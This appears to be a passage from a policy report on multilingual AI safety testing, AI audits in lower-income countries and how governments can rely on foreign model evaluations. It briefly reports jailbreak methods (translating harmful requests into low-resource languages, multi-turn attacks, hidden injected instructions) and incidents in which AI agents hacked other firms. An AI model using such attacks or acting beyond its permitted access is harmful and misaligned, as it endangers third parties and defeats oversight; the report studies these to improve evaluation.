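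Two AI models scored the agents' work. One disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The scorers generally did worst in Kiswahili, Telugu and Hindi. Kiswahili had been among the easiest languages for the scorer in February, so a scorer that works well on chatbot answers in one language may not work well on agents in the same language.

The upper end of these ranges is very poor. Reviewers passed roughly 35% of all tasks, so a rule that failed every task would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time. A scorer that disagrees with reviewers 41% of the time may be doing worse than that rule, and its mistakes are more dangerous. The comparison is approximate because pass rates varied by language and reviewers left some tasks unscored.

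The scorers were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human reviewers. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the scorers treated the request as harmless. In others, an agent began a harmful task, then stopped to ask a question. The reviewers failed it for starting, but some scorers passed it because it hadn't finished.

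Scorers' mistakes can also make research on the models harder to interpret. South Korea's institute found that larger models generally passed more tasks than smaller ones, but one large model did worse than its smaller version on fraud. The researchers couldn't tell whether the large model was less safe or the scorer had mislabelled the smaller one's answers.

### Is it the model or the translation?

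A low score on a translated test doesn't necessarily mean the model is unsafe in that language. One Telugu prompt in the February test asked whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent. The model's reply switched between Telugu and English and drifted to the birthplace of the actress Reese Witherspoon. The model clearly failed, but its reply is little evidence of whether it would protect someone's privacy. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that safety tests with open-ended answers often confuse unsafe behaviour with basic grammatical failure. The network's reviewers added a "not applicable" label for such cases.

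The agent test's scoring also mixes competence with safety. On the vague tasks, an agent failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate its tools, so the smaller agent's average pass rate of 23% doesn't mean it acted harmfully in the other 77% of tasks. Even in English, the agent failed about 30% of harmless tasks because it couldn't carry them out.

The testers caused some of those failures. They had to translate about 1,000 tools as well as the tasks, and if they changed a person's name in a task but not in the matching tool, the agent couldn't find that person. France's institute tried different scoring instructions, with a separate question about whether a tool had failed. This is sensible because a broken tool and a dangerous agent need different fixes.

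A good translation can still be wrong for its audience. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some requests that were supposed to be malicious no longer were. These faults call for different checks:

| Source of the fault | Example | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It answers a Kiswahili question in English or just repeats it | A native speaker reads the question and the answer |
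| Translated test | A task and its tool give the same person different names | A person completes the task with the translated tools |
| Scorer | It passes a warning followed by harmful instructions | People mark a random sample again |
| Setting | A malicious request in one country is lawful in another | Local experts decide which answers are acceptable |

Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers rather than to reviewers' opinions. This makes the gap more credible, but it doesn't rule out translation as the cause, because a badly translated question can also produce a different answer.

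*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) describes a clearer case of poor translation. The makers of a dataset called UbuntuGuard used the same process for material in Swahili and in Hausa, a major West African language. They set a minimum translation quality score of 70. Swahili policy documents scored 93 and Hausa ones only 66, but the makers released both. An automated program gave these scores, and such programs may be less accurate in Hausa. But it gave Hausa conversations 93, so the low score for the policy documents probably reflects a real weakness.

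### The data behind the safeguards

Developers need examples of harmful requests and good answers to train a model's safeguards, and separate examples to test them. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) reports a large gap in models' abilities and safety outside a fairly small group of dominant languages. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a growing language gap in safety research. According to *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI*, safety work outside English often comes later and relies on translated data, fewer human raters and less red-teaming.

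Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 datasets to see what a developer would find in Hausa, Swahili and French. They assessed each language in a dataset separately, because a dataset that covers 14 languages well on average may cover one of them very badly. They found no examples about self-harm in Hausa. The only ones in Swahili were translations, which may miss the indirect ways people talk about suicide.

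The Hausa data were also the hardest to obtain. One announced dataset of more than 17,000 labelled tweets was never released. Another, TukaBench, has 986 Hausa prompts according to its paper, but only 300 were available to download. TukaBench's automated scorer agreed with people on 69.4% of Hausa answers.

More data wouldn't automatically solve the scoring problem, because people disagree about what counts as harmful, and an automated scorer can't reliably match human judgment when people's judgments differ. Researchers measure agreement between people on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Swahili datasets scored between 0.13 and 0.55, while the two Hausa datasets with a reported figure scored 0.66 and 0.75. The lowest Swahili figure comes from a careful project that recruited local fact-checkers but asked them to apply a severity scale designed for several countries.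 Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories more than the people applying them, which seems reasonable.

Translating English data is the cheapest way to fill these gaps, but it may not work well. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, cites research in which naively translated training data made performance worse. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) points out that people also mix languages in ordinary conversation, while developers often design safety filters in English. A model could do well on formal Hindi and still misunderstand a message that is half Hindi and half English.

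### Is the gap narrowing?

The safety gap between languages has probably narrowed for the simplest attacks. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Marx and Dunaiski repeated earlier tests on newer commercial models. These models resisted most attempts to get a harmful answer by translating a single request into a less common language, but attacks spread over several messages still succeeded about 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language.

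Onuoha and colleagues suggest that a lack of data may explain this pattern. They found plenty of single messages by native speakers of Hausa and Swahili, but no natively written safety conversations with several turns. They acknowledge that they can't prove the connection. They also observed that the longer attacks worked about as often in English, which has far more data, so missing African-language data can't be the main reason these attacks succeed, although it may make the weakness harder to find and fix.

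Another 2026 result points the other way. In a test called LSR, models refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only about 40% in Hausa. The test had only 14 prompts in each language, all written by one person, and no other native speaker reviewed the Hausa. Both studies predate the models released in autumn 2026, so a government shouldn't assume either that the newest models have closed the gap or that they still have the weaknesses found in 2023.

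### Clinics and ultrasound scans

When a model is used in a new country, more than the language changes. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives the example that safeguards designed elsewhere may not recognise an East African scam that uses mobile money and local languages. The panel released the report on 1 July and plans a full one in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

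In health care, the panel found measurable benefits where translation into local languages was reliable and patients could get follow-up treatment. Health workers in Rwanda responded well to an AI tool that translated into and out of Kinyarwanda. Later studies in Kenya found that similar support in English improved outcomes. Good outcomes in English don't show that the translated tool is equally safe, and health workers can like a tool without noticing its mistakes.

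Small translation errors add up. Suppose a medical chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly in English, and translation preserves the important meaning 95% of the time in each direction. If the errors are independent and never cancel out, a patient gets a correct answer in

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 86%

of cases. An English test would report an error rate of 5%, but patients would experience one of 14%. To find the difference, testers have to put the question in the patient's language and check the answer that the patient receives.

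Even a perfect translation can't correct a test whose expected answers don't suit the clinic. A chatbot might score well for recommending a scan that the nearest hospital can't perform, or a drug that the national treatment guidelines don't include. The Kenyan group Qhala didn't need to run any models to critique HealthBench. Adan and colleagues count that critique among the few documented cases in which Africans fully controlled how they framed an evaluation. A health ministry could also review a benchmark cheaply before using it, with a few local doctors and the office computers they already have.

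The fetal ultrasound study described earlier is more encouraging. As with the rotavirus vaccine, results from Europe weren't enough to predict how well the model would work elsewhere. But researchers could adjust the model using data from a handful of local patients, which they can't do with a vaccine, and it then performed well in five African countries.

The study is too small to show that the model is safe in any one country. Its 120 African patients average 24 per country, and the researchers used some of them to adapt the model. A model that failed badly on one patient in 20 would still have a 29% chance of having no such failures in a test on 24 patients. A hospital could reduce that risk by having its own specialists check the model's first few hundred scans.

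## Why are AI systems in use in lower-income countries so rarely audited?

Few hospitals or ministries get an outside check of the AI systems they use. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments from the past ten years in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. By contrast, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, though nobody knows how many are still running.

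Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that auditing mainly lacks paying customers, and that skilled auditors would follow if somebody with power over these systems had to fund audits. The Eticas Foundation, the non-profit arm of a company that audits algorithms, published their paper. Their argument is at least partly right, but paying for an audit doesn't guarantee that it will be honest.

### What the count includes

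Galdon Clavell and Magaard use "audit" in the strict sense given earlier, and add that the work has to examine the training data, the model's behaviour or its effects. They exclude journalism, advocacy, policy surveys and reports on how ready a country is for AI. Their total of fewer than twenty also includes some looser assessments, and by the strictest definition they put it at ten to fifteen. These are the cases they describe:

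| Place | What evaluators examined | Type of work |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Software that predicts which patients will deteriorate | Audit by Eticas, published |
| Unnamed Latin American country | Risk scores for children | Audit by Eticas, unpublished |
| Unnamed Latin American country | Matching of job seekers to vacancies | Audit by Eticas, unpublished |
| Salta, Argentina | Predictions of teenage pregnancy | University audit using the published method |
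| Buenos Aires, Argentina | Facial recognition for finding fugitives | Technical examination ordered by a court |
| India | Commercial face and speech recognition | Three academic audits |
| India | Wage payments under a rural jobs scheme | Analysis of payment records |
| Telangana, India | Software that links people's welfare records | Attempted audit, refused access |
| Chile | More than a dozen public-sector models | Joint assessments, published as summaries |
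| Colombia | Classification of households for welfare | Study of documents |
| Africa and Asia Pacific | Thirteen systems | Short assessments by Eticas |

The total depends on how the two batches, one in Chile and one in Africa and Asia Pacific, are counted. Counting each batch once gives 13 entries, or 11 without the unpublished audits. Counting every system separately gives at least 37, so "fewer than twenty" refers more to projects than to systems.

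Few of these projects took place in lower-income countries, as Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia are all richer. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. The three Indian studies are the only published work from a lower-income country that they accept as an audit. Those studies found that commercial services did much worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western benchmarks.

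Other kinds of evaluation are more common. In a July 2025 study by OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health, which covered nearly 40,000 patient visits in Nairobi, clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors (Devex, *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*). The study isn't on the Eticas list, perhaps because the developer helped to run it. A year later, *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) reported on a new study of an AI tool in Nairobi that also looked at whether patients benefited.

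### A score of 0.94 and 4,781 false alarms

The most detailed case is an audit that its sponsors never published. In 2019 and 2020, Eticas examined a national system in Latin America that scores children's risk of having their rights violated. The system uses 280 variables from seven official sources, including school and criminal records, and its data cover 3.9 million children. Every month, local childhood offices in pilot areas receive a list of children to prioritise, with alerts for the top 5%.

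The developers reported a score of 0.94 on a measure called the area under the curve. This means that if someone randomly picks one child who had the outcome and one who did not, the model will give the first child the higher score 94% of the time. A caseworker could easily misread this as meaning that the model is right about 94% of children.

The outcome was entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family, which happens to about 3 children in 1,000. At the threshold for alerts, the model detected 73% of them. For every 100,000 children, that gives:

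| | Separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

About one flagged child in 23 was separated, nearly 15 times the average rate. The list could therefore help an office decide whom to visit first, but being on it would be a terrible reason to remove a child from home.

The 0.94 doesn't depend on how common separation is, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard aren't quite right that the rarity of separation inflates it. Rarity affects the number of false alarms. If 30% of children were separated and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 87% of its flags would be correct.

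Eticas recommended that the ministry tell caseworkers the detection rate instead of the headline score. Caseworkers would then know that the model misses about a quarter of the children it is meant to identify. They would also need the number of false alarms, since a model that flagged every child would have a detection rate of 100%.

Some of the 4,781 children may nevertheless have been in serious danger. The developers had tried five outcomes and chosen separation because the model could predict it best. But a severely abused child may never enter a separation programme, because it is full, a judge decides against it or the agency never hears of the case. The model therefore identifies children who resemble those the agency has already separated from their families.

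This could explain several differences between groups. The model gave citizens a high-risk score 1.62 times as often as foreign children, many of whom lack the identity number that links official records. Children with a relative who had been through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk score. Children with less educated parents and children in poorer municipalities also scored higher. So did Indigenous children, even though the developers had left indigenous status out of the model.

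The groups may face different risks, so these differences don't prove that the model is unfair. To find out, an auditor would need to compare how often the model misses children in each group. Eticas recommended this analysis and advised the ministry to record indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only.

The developers had also left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the training data, although the system scores them every month. Derechos Digitales' *AI and Inclusion* describes the same choice in Chile's Child Alert System, using documents released under a transparency law. The Chilean developers needed to follow each child for two years, and older teenagers would have turned 18 before the end. They still recommended using the model on this group, assuming its risks were like those of 14- and 15-year-olds, which they could not test with their own data.

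Eticas delivered its report in March 2020. The institutions that commissioned it never published it, so outsiders can't check the figures or find out whether the ministry acted on them. Derechos Digitales could at least point to documents that readers can request.

### One missed death in a Brazilian hospital

The Brazilian audit of Robot Laura is public, so readers can check its conclusions against the counts. Robot Laura is software that uses patients' vital signs to warn hospital staff when someone may be deteriorating. By 2021 it had processed 8.6 million patient visits in 40 hospitals and clinics. The Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean, commissioned the audit, and the company behind the software volunteered for it.

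Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura* (2021) analyses 2,874 records from one hospital. The auditors dropped seven patients under 18 because there were too few to judge. Among the rest, the system flagged 818 patients as likely to die, and 421 patients died:

| Patients | Deaths | Deaths missed | Patients flagged | Flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–39 | 12 | 1 (8.3%) | 28 | 11 (39%) |
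| Men 18–39 | 20 | 1 (5.0%) | 28 | 19 (68%) |
| Women 40–59 | 52 | 4 (7.7%) | 114 | 48 (42%) |
| Men 40–59 | 60 | 2 (3.3%) | 102 | 58 (57%) |
| Women 60 and over | 122 | 6 (4.9%) | 256 | 116 (45%) |
| Men 60 and over | 155 | 9 (5.8%) | 290 | 146 (50%) |

Overall, the system caught about 95% of deaths, with roughly one false alarm for each correct warning. This is a reasonable trade-off in a hospital, where a false alarm may take only a few minutes of a nurse's time. Some of the false alarms may have been successes, because the system was already in use and a warning could have led staff to save the patient.

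The auditors concluded that the system underestimates the risk to women aged 18 to 39, and recommended warning hospital staff. But the system missed only one death among these women, and it also missed one among men of the same age. If it had caught the one death among the women, their group would have had the best result in the table. The figures also suggest that the system underestimates the risk to women aged 40 to 59, but the difference is only two deaths.

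The auditors also cite the low share of flagged young women who died, but this is evidence of the opposite problem. The system flagged 28 young women, of whom 12 died, so it overestimated their risk, and by a larger factor than for young men. Galdon Clavell and Magaard repeat the original conclusion five years later without giving the number of deaths.

Other findings did not require a large sample. The system showed a coded patient name next to the bed number, which made it easier to identify the patient. The auditors also recommended explaining the model's purpose, data and error rates to staff and patients. According to a blog post from the Inter-American Development Bank, the company's team received the results to help it improve the product. The post argues that such audits should be required for AI that directly affects people's wellbeing.

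### Thirteen quick assessments

Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas assessed thirteen systems with GIZ, Germany's development agency. Twelve were in lower-income countries and the other was in Indonesia. The systems included a landslide warning system in Rwanda, a tool that detects disease in Ghanaian cashew trees and a Kenyan chatbot that helps people find government services. Development teams answered a survey, shared data and code, and went through the risks with Eticas and local experts.

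Eticas doesn't call these projects audits, because it used a lighter method designed around GIZ's needs. It still found practical problems. In Uganda, a system that estimates coffee yields from photographs needed a better balance of men and women in its training data, and its developers had to anonymise farmers' records before releasing them. A service that gives farming advice in Kenya and India had checked its answers carefully but had no organised defence against malicious instructions hidden in text. It also had no plan for AI incidents, and it was unclear who would be responsible if farmers received bad advice.

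Most of the systems were at an early stage, when such faults are cheap to fix. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say the work was also inexpensive, but they give no prices, so a ministry couldn't use the paper to draw up a budget. They also don't report how many recommendations the teams carried out. A team that followed them all got no certificate, no advantage in bidding for contracts and no easier access to funding.

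### Money, access and skill

Every Eticas project in these countries happened because a development bank, aid agency or UN programme chose to fund it, not because a law required it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that auditing capacity develops where someone pays for audits. The World Bank describes a similar low-demand trap in product testing. The United Kingdom, by comparison, had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024, with more than 12,500 employees.

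Galdon Clavell and Magaard think funders can change this faster than regulators can. About a dozen institutions provide most of the estimated $350 million to $600 million a year for AI in development, and as far as the two know, none makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. They want every grant, loan or public contract for AI to require an independent evaluation and to include money for it in the project's budget. Riskier systems would get more scrutiny, and evaluation would continue after launch. Evaluators would study what happens to people as well as how the model scores, and the contract would guarantee, before anyone knew the results, that they would be published. The money would also pay for tests that work with any company's model.

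Eticas would benefit from this proposal because its commercial arm sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is also president of an international association of algorithm auditors. The paper discloses both interests. They don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to seek independent evidence. Much of the evidence here comes from Eticas's own projects, including two audits that outsiders cannot read.

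There is also more money for evaluation than the argument implies. Wellcome's *EVAH* describes a three-year, $60 million programme to evaluate health AI in low- and middle-income countries, which the British charity funds with the Gates and Novo Nordisk foundations. EVAH's *Research Projects* lists studies in eleven countries, nine of them lower-income, including a randomised trial with frontline health workers in two Indian states. At $20 million a year, the programme equals 3% to 6% of the estimated annual funding for AI in development. But it covers only health tools, so a funder can still pay for a welfare algorithm without paying anyone to check it. No further calls for proposals are planned.

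Auditors needed legal power to examine the systems used in Telangana and Buenos Aires. Amnesty International, a large organisation with technical staff, tried to audit Telangana's welfare software but could not get access to it, a problem that money would not have solved. In Buenos Aires, two civil-society groups went to court, and the judge ordered technical examinations. These revealed searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. Both cases fit the view of Adan and colleagues that more resources on the same terms would leave a gap in control.

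Skill also matters more than the argument about funded demand suggests. When funders did pay for audits, they often hired Eticas, a firm founded in Spain, so their money did not automatically create local auditors. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recognise this risk and say that countries where the systems are used must build and maintain their own auditing capacity. The mistake about young women in Brazil shows that even experienced auditors need someone able to check their work.

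Chile has gone further in building local skill. According to Índice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms*, GobLab, a laboratory at Adolfo Ibáñez University, sought money from the development bank's innovation arm and started with public procurement. A document from Chile's finance ministry describes the pensions agency working with the university to check a predictive model for bias. But the university also won the contract to develop the Child Alert model, and GobLab's director was on the project team. The people who build a system shouldn't also audit it, though a small country may have few other experts to choose from.

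### When factories chose their auditors

Requiring companies to buy audits can produce many reports that contain very little accurate information. The Indian pollution audits mentioned earlier began in 1996, when a court in the state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to submit an audit every year. The factories had to hire and pay the auditors, which created funded demand, and certified firms were available to meet it.

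The resulting reports were unreliable. A factory could buy one for $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' readings with independent technicians' measurements of the same pollutants in the same places. In 29% of cases, the auditor had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention.

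The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, they made four changes:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

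False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Pollution fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the rules and not from the auditors' skill. 3ie, an organisation that supports impact evaluations, later reported that Gujarat's regulator was changing its rules to make audits independent.

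The four changes took effect together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The central fund alone might achieve much less if nobody checked the auditors' work. The result may also differ for AI, where an auditor has to decide what to test as well as measure it. Rechecking could be easier for AI, though, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while a second auditor could run the same tests on the same version of a model and the same records, provided that the first had kept them and the owner allowed access.

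If a funder only told each developer to get an independent audit, it would recreate Gujarat's old system. Developers would look for cheap, lenient auditors, and honest auditors would lose business. The funder could instead choose the auditor, pay a realistic fee and have another team repeat some of the work. It would also need to enforce the rule. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring algorithms, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered had published one, according to research that Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite.

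Even when the funder pays for the audit, a conflict of interest remains, because a development bank may not want to learn that a project it financed works badly. In the child-welfare case, the institution that had funded the system pushed for the audit and helped Eticas get the data, yet the report stayed secret. A contract that let the auditor publish after a fixed period would have taken the decision about publication away from both the bank and the ministry.

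## What can a government without its own testers do about a model deployed worldwide?

An audit covers a system that a hospital or ministry has chosen to use. But people in every country use foreign AI models that their governments never bought, and criminals abroad can use the same models against those people. A government without testers can rely on other countries' results for some of the risks from these models but needs local evidence for others. It also has much more legal power over a chatbot used by a local clinic than over one used by a hacker abroad.

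### Model risks and deployment risks

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) distinguishes model risks, which come from what a model can do, from deployment risks, which come from how institutions and people use it. Help with a cyberattack is a model risk, while an automated welfare system that gives people no way to appeal is a deployment risk. Orembo works for the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

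Model risks easily cross borders. If a model can break into a bank's network in London, it can probably do the same to a bank in Lusaka that runs the same software, and the attacker doesn't have to be in either city. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signatories of an industry letter the following month expected AI-enabled attacks to become more common and more complicated.

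One good test of this ability can therefore serve every country. If 100 governments each paid $28,000 for the same long agent test, they would spend $2.8 million in total and all learn much the same thing. A second team might catch the first team's mistake, but the hundredth would add almost nothing. However, the other 99 governments benefit only if the tester shares the result, and they still won't learn from it how well their own banks could withstand an attack.

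Assessing the risks of a deployed model takes local evidence. Orembo cites an example from the UN's scientific panel on AI in which machines mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. Testers can find such an error only if they test in the patient's language. Whether it hurts anyone also depends on the clinic, since a nurse who speaks both languages may notice the error but may miss it if overworked.

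A weakness that appears in only one language can put people in other countries at risk. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack in English but agrees in Hausa, a criminal anywhere can translate the request into Hausa. A Nigerian team that finds the weakness protects people in Britain as well as Nigeria, so frontier testers have a selfish reason to want evaluators in countries whose languages they don't speak.

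### The dispute in Geneva

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Secretary-General Guterres argued in his opening speech that "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. He said incompatible rules raise costs and protect no one (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). At a summit in India earlier that year, he made a commercial case for shared benchmarks, saying they would let a start-up in New Delhi expand abroad with confidence (The Statesman, *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance*, 2026).

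Orembo objects that this assumes countries already agree on what safety means. The safety session was about making national frameworks compatible, so delegates spent little time on which harms the frameworks should cover. By Orembo's account, a delegate from Pakistan said that a small group of countries and companies is writing the standards, and a South African wanted frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that when infrastructure is concentrated, the evidence about AI's risks is too.

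The Costa Rican point explains how harms can be overlooked unintentionally. If the best-equipped institutes mostly study deception and biological weapons, most of the published evidence will be about those risks, and governments that use this evidence to set priorities will choose them again. Kenya's part in the joint test of AI agents supports this, since its staff added new tasks on fraud.

The two sides share some concerns. Guterres also warned about the concentration of computing power and talent, and he called for safety tests designed for children. Orembo accepts that frontier risks deserve serious attention. Those risks matter to poorer countries too, since the same attack may do more harm to a weakly defended hospital.

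Orembo is right that a model could pass every frontier test and still cause harm in a particular country. But better frontier tests would not fix some of Orembo's examples. An AI safety institute can't give a welfare claimant the right to appeal or let a citizen refuse a digital identity card. Those rights need a national law and an official or court to enforce it. A common method for measuring cyberattack skills would not stop a country from passing or enforcing such a law. The harder dispute is over money and staff, and neither Guterres nor Orembo shows how much of either goes to each kind of risk.

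### How far can governments rely on current AI tests?

Medicines, vaccines and aircraft suggested five conditions for relying on a foreign assessment. Current AI practice meets some of them in part.

A government can rely on another assessor's findings only if its product is the same one the assessor examined. This is easy to check for an open-weight model, because identical files have the same digital fingerprint. But a developer can change a model that it runs on its own servers, and new versions arrive quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November but covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. Between those dates, METR published an assessment of a newer model, Mythos 5.1. A clinic that builds a chatbot on a model also adds its own instructions and documents, which METR has never seen.

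Outside assessments of AI models are becoming more independent, but from a low starting point. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten business days of access and ran only a few tests of its own. It wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this and took no payment. But a foreign government reading the summary would still rely largely on Anthropic's own work, much as Ethiopia's aviation regulator relied on Boeing's.

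Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its risk assessments, and evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. METR has also been willing to disagree. In its November review, it accepted that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR can publish such a judgement but, unlike a medicines regulator, can't stop a release.

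A government that relies on other people's tests also needs to see the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

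METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's own conclusions depended on it. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't judge the missing evidence for themselves. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

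Even a parliament in a rich country could not get the full version of METR's report. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for it, and the company refused a week later. Writing for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

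Medicines regulators already share unredacted reports with one another in confidence. Drug companies have competitors too, so commercial secrecy alone isn't enough reason for AI developers to refuse the same arrangement. Leaks may be more damaging in AI, though, if the documents would help someone build a more dangerous model.

For many model risks, it is reasonable to assume that conditions of use are similar across countries, but not for a medical chatbot, because results vary so much between languages. The last condition is local monitoring, which a government can do the most about by itself. Kenya's Communications Authority has set up a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for supervising new AI applications. Orembo welcomes it but says Kenya still lacks the technical capacity to test imported frontier models. Community groups can help because they often hear about harm before it is formally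 reported. A health ministry could start with a phone line for nurses to report problems and one person to review the reports.

When these conditions are only partly met, good results lose more credibility than bad ones. If the developer supplied the evidence and edited the summary, a reassuring result may be too optimistic, but a worrying one is hard to dismiss. Limited testing time also makes evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one that doesn't exist. A government without its own testers can therefore treat a bad test result from abroad as a warning straight away, but should be slower to accept a good one as proof of safety.

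### Who learned about the cryptographic weaknesses?

Findings about dangerous abilities can be too sensitive to publish, so governments may learn of them only if a developer or an ally chooses to tell them. In December 2026, the US government knew about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet before almost everyone else. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said each company had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly reported them to the US government. The companies also consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

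| Audience | What it learned | How |
|---|---|---|
| US government | The weaknesses, before any public announcement | The two companies |
| Britain's cybersecurity agency | Enough to call the discovery new and valid | Its US partner, through classified channels |
| Operators of the most sensitive US networks | To speed up their move to newer encryption immediately | Advice from the National Security Agency (NSA) |
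| The public and most other governments | That some cryptography in use is affected, but not which algorithms | Statements on 2, 3 and 5 December |

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's agency would not name the algorithms or say who had found the weaknesses. The agency's chief technology officer referred those questions to the NSA, so even a close American ally was not free to share what it knew.

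There is a good case for this secrecy, since criminals could use a detailed description and replacing encryption takes years. The remedy is also public. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA published guidance telling operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods and adopt the government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. The guidance also suggested that larger versions of older algorithms might serve as a stopgap. A ministry in Lusaka can follow the same guidance.

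But the ministry can't tell which systems to fix first. Suppose it has 40, the weaknesses affect ten, and it can afford to replace ten this year. If it knew which ten, it could fix them all. If it chose at random, it would fix

10 × 10 / 40 = 2.5

of them on average. It would sensibly start with its most important systems instead, though these may not be the affected ones.

Governments outside the circle also have to take it on trust that there is no immediate threat. The NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so other countries have reason to wonder whether the agency would tell them about every weakness. Nothing published so far suggests that it held back a warning in this case.

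Governments could share incident reports more freely than instructions for an attack. A report could describe what an agent did, which safeguards failed and how long the company took to respond without explaining how to repeat the attack. At a summit in Barbados in November, Guterres called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, and for member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

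### What the EU can demand

Most governments have no frontier developer under their own jurisdiction. Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the Geneva dialogue, said in an interview that such companies are basically concentrated in the United States and China (allAfrica, 2026). Other countries have to regulate them as foreign suppliers.

The EU is by far the best placed to act on a model deployed worldwide. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce risks. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Commission can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI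 models, block market access*, it can also restrict a model's sale in the EU wherever the developer is based, and can fine a developer just for refusing to supply information.

The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions, and it has moved cautiously so far. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had already hacked other firms when Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in mid-October. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI law covers these incidents, because it exempts some research (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month.

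Other countries may benefit if the EU acts. A developer that has to retrain a model to resist misuse will probably sell the safer version everywhere, because maintaining two versions is expensive. But it could instead add a filter for European customers only or keep the model out of Europe, and neither would help anyone in Ghana. The AI Act does allow the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed an agreement to protect it.

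### What a smaller market can demand

Lower-income countries have also taken on foreign technology companies, with mixed results:

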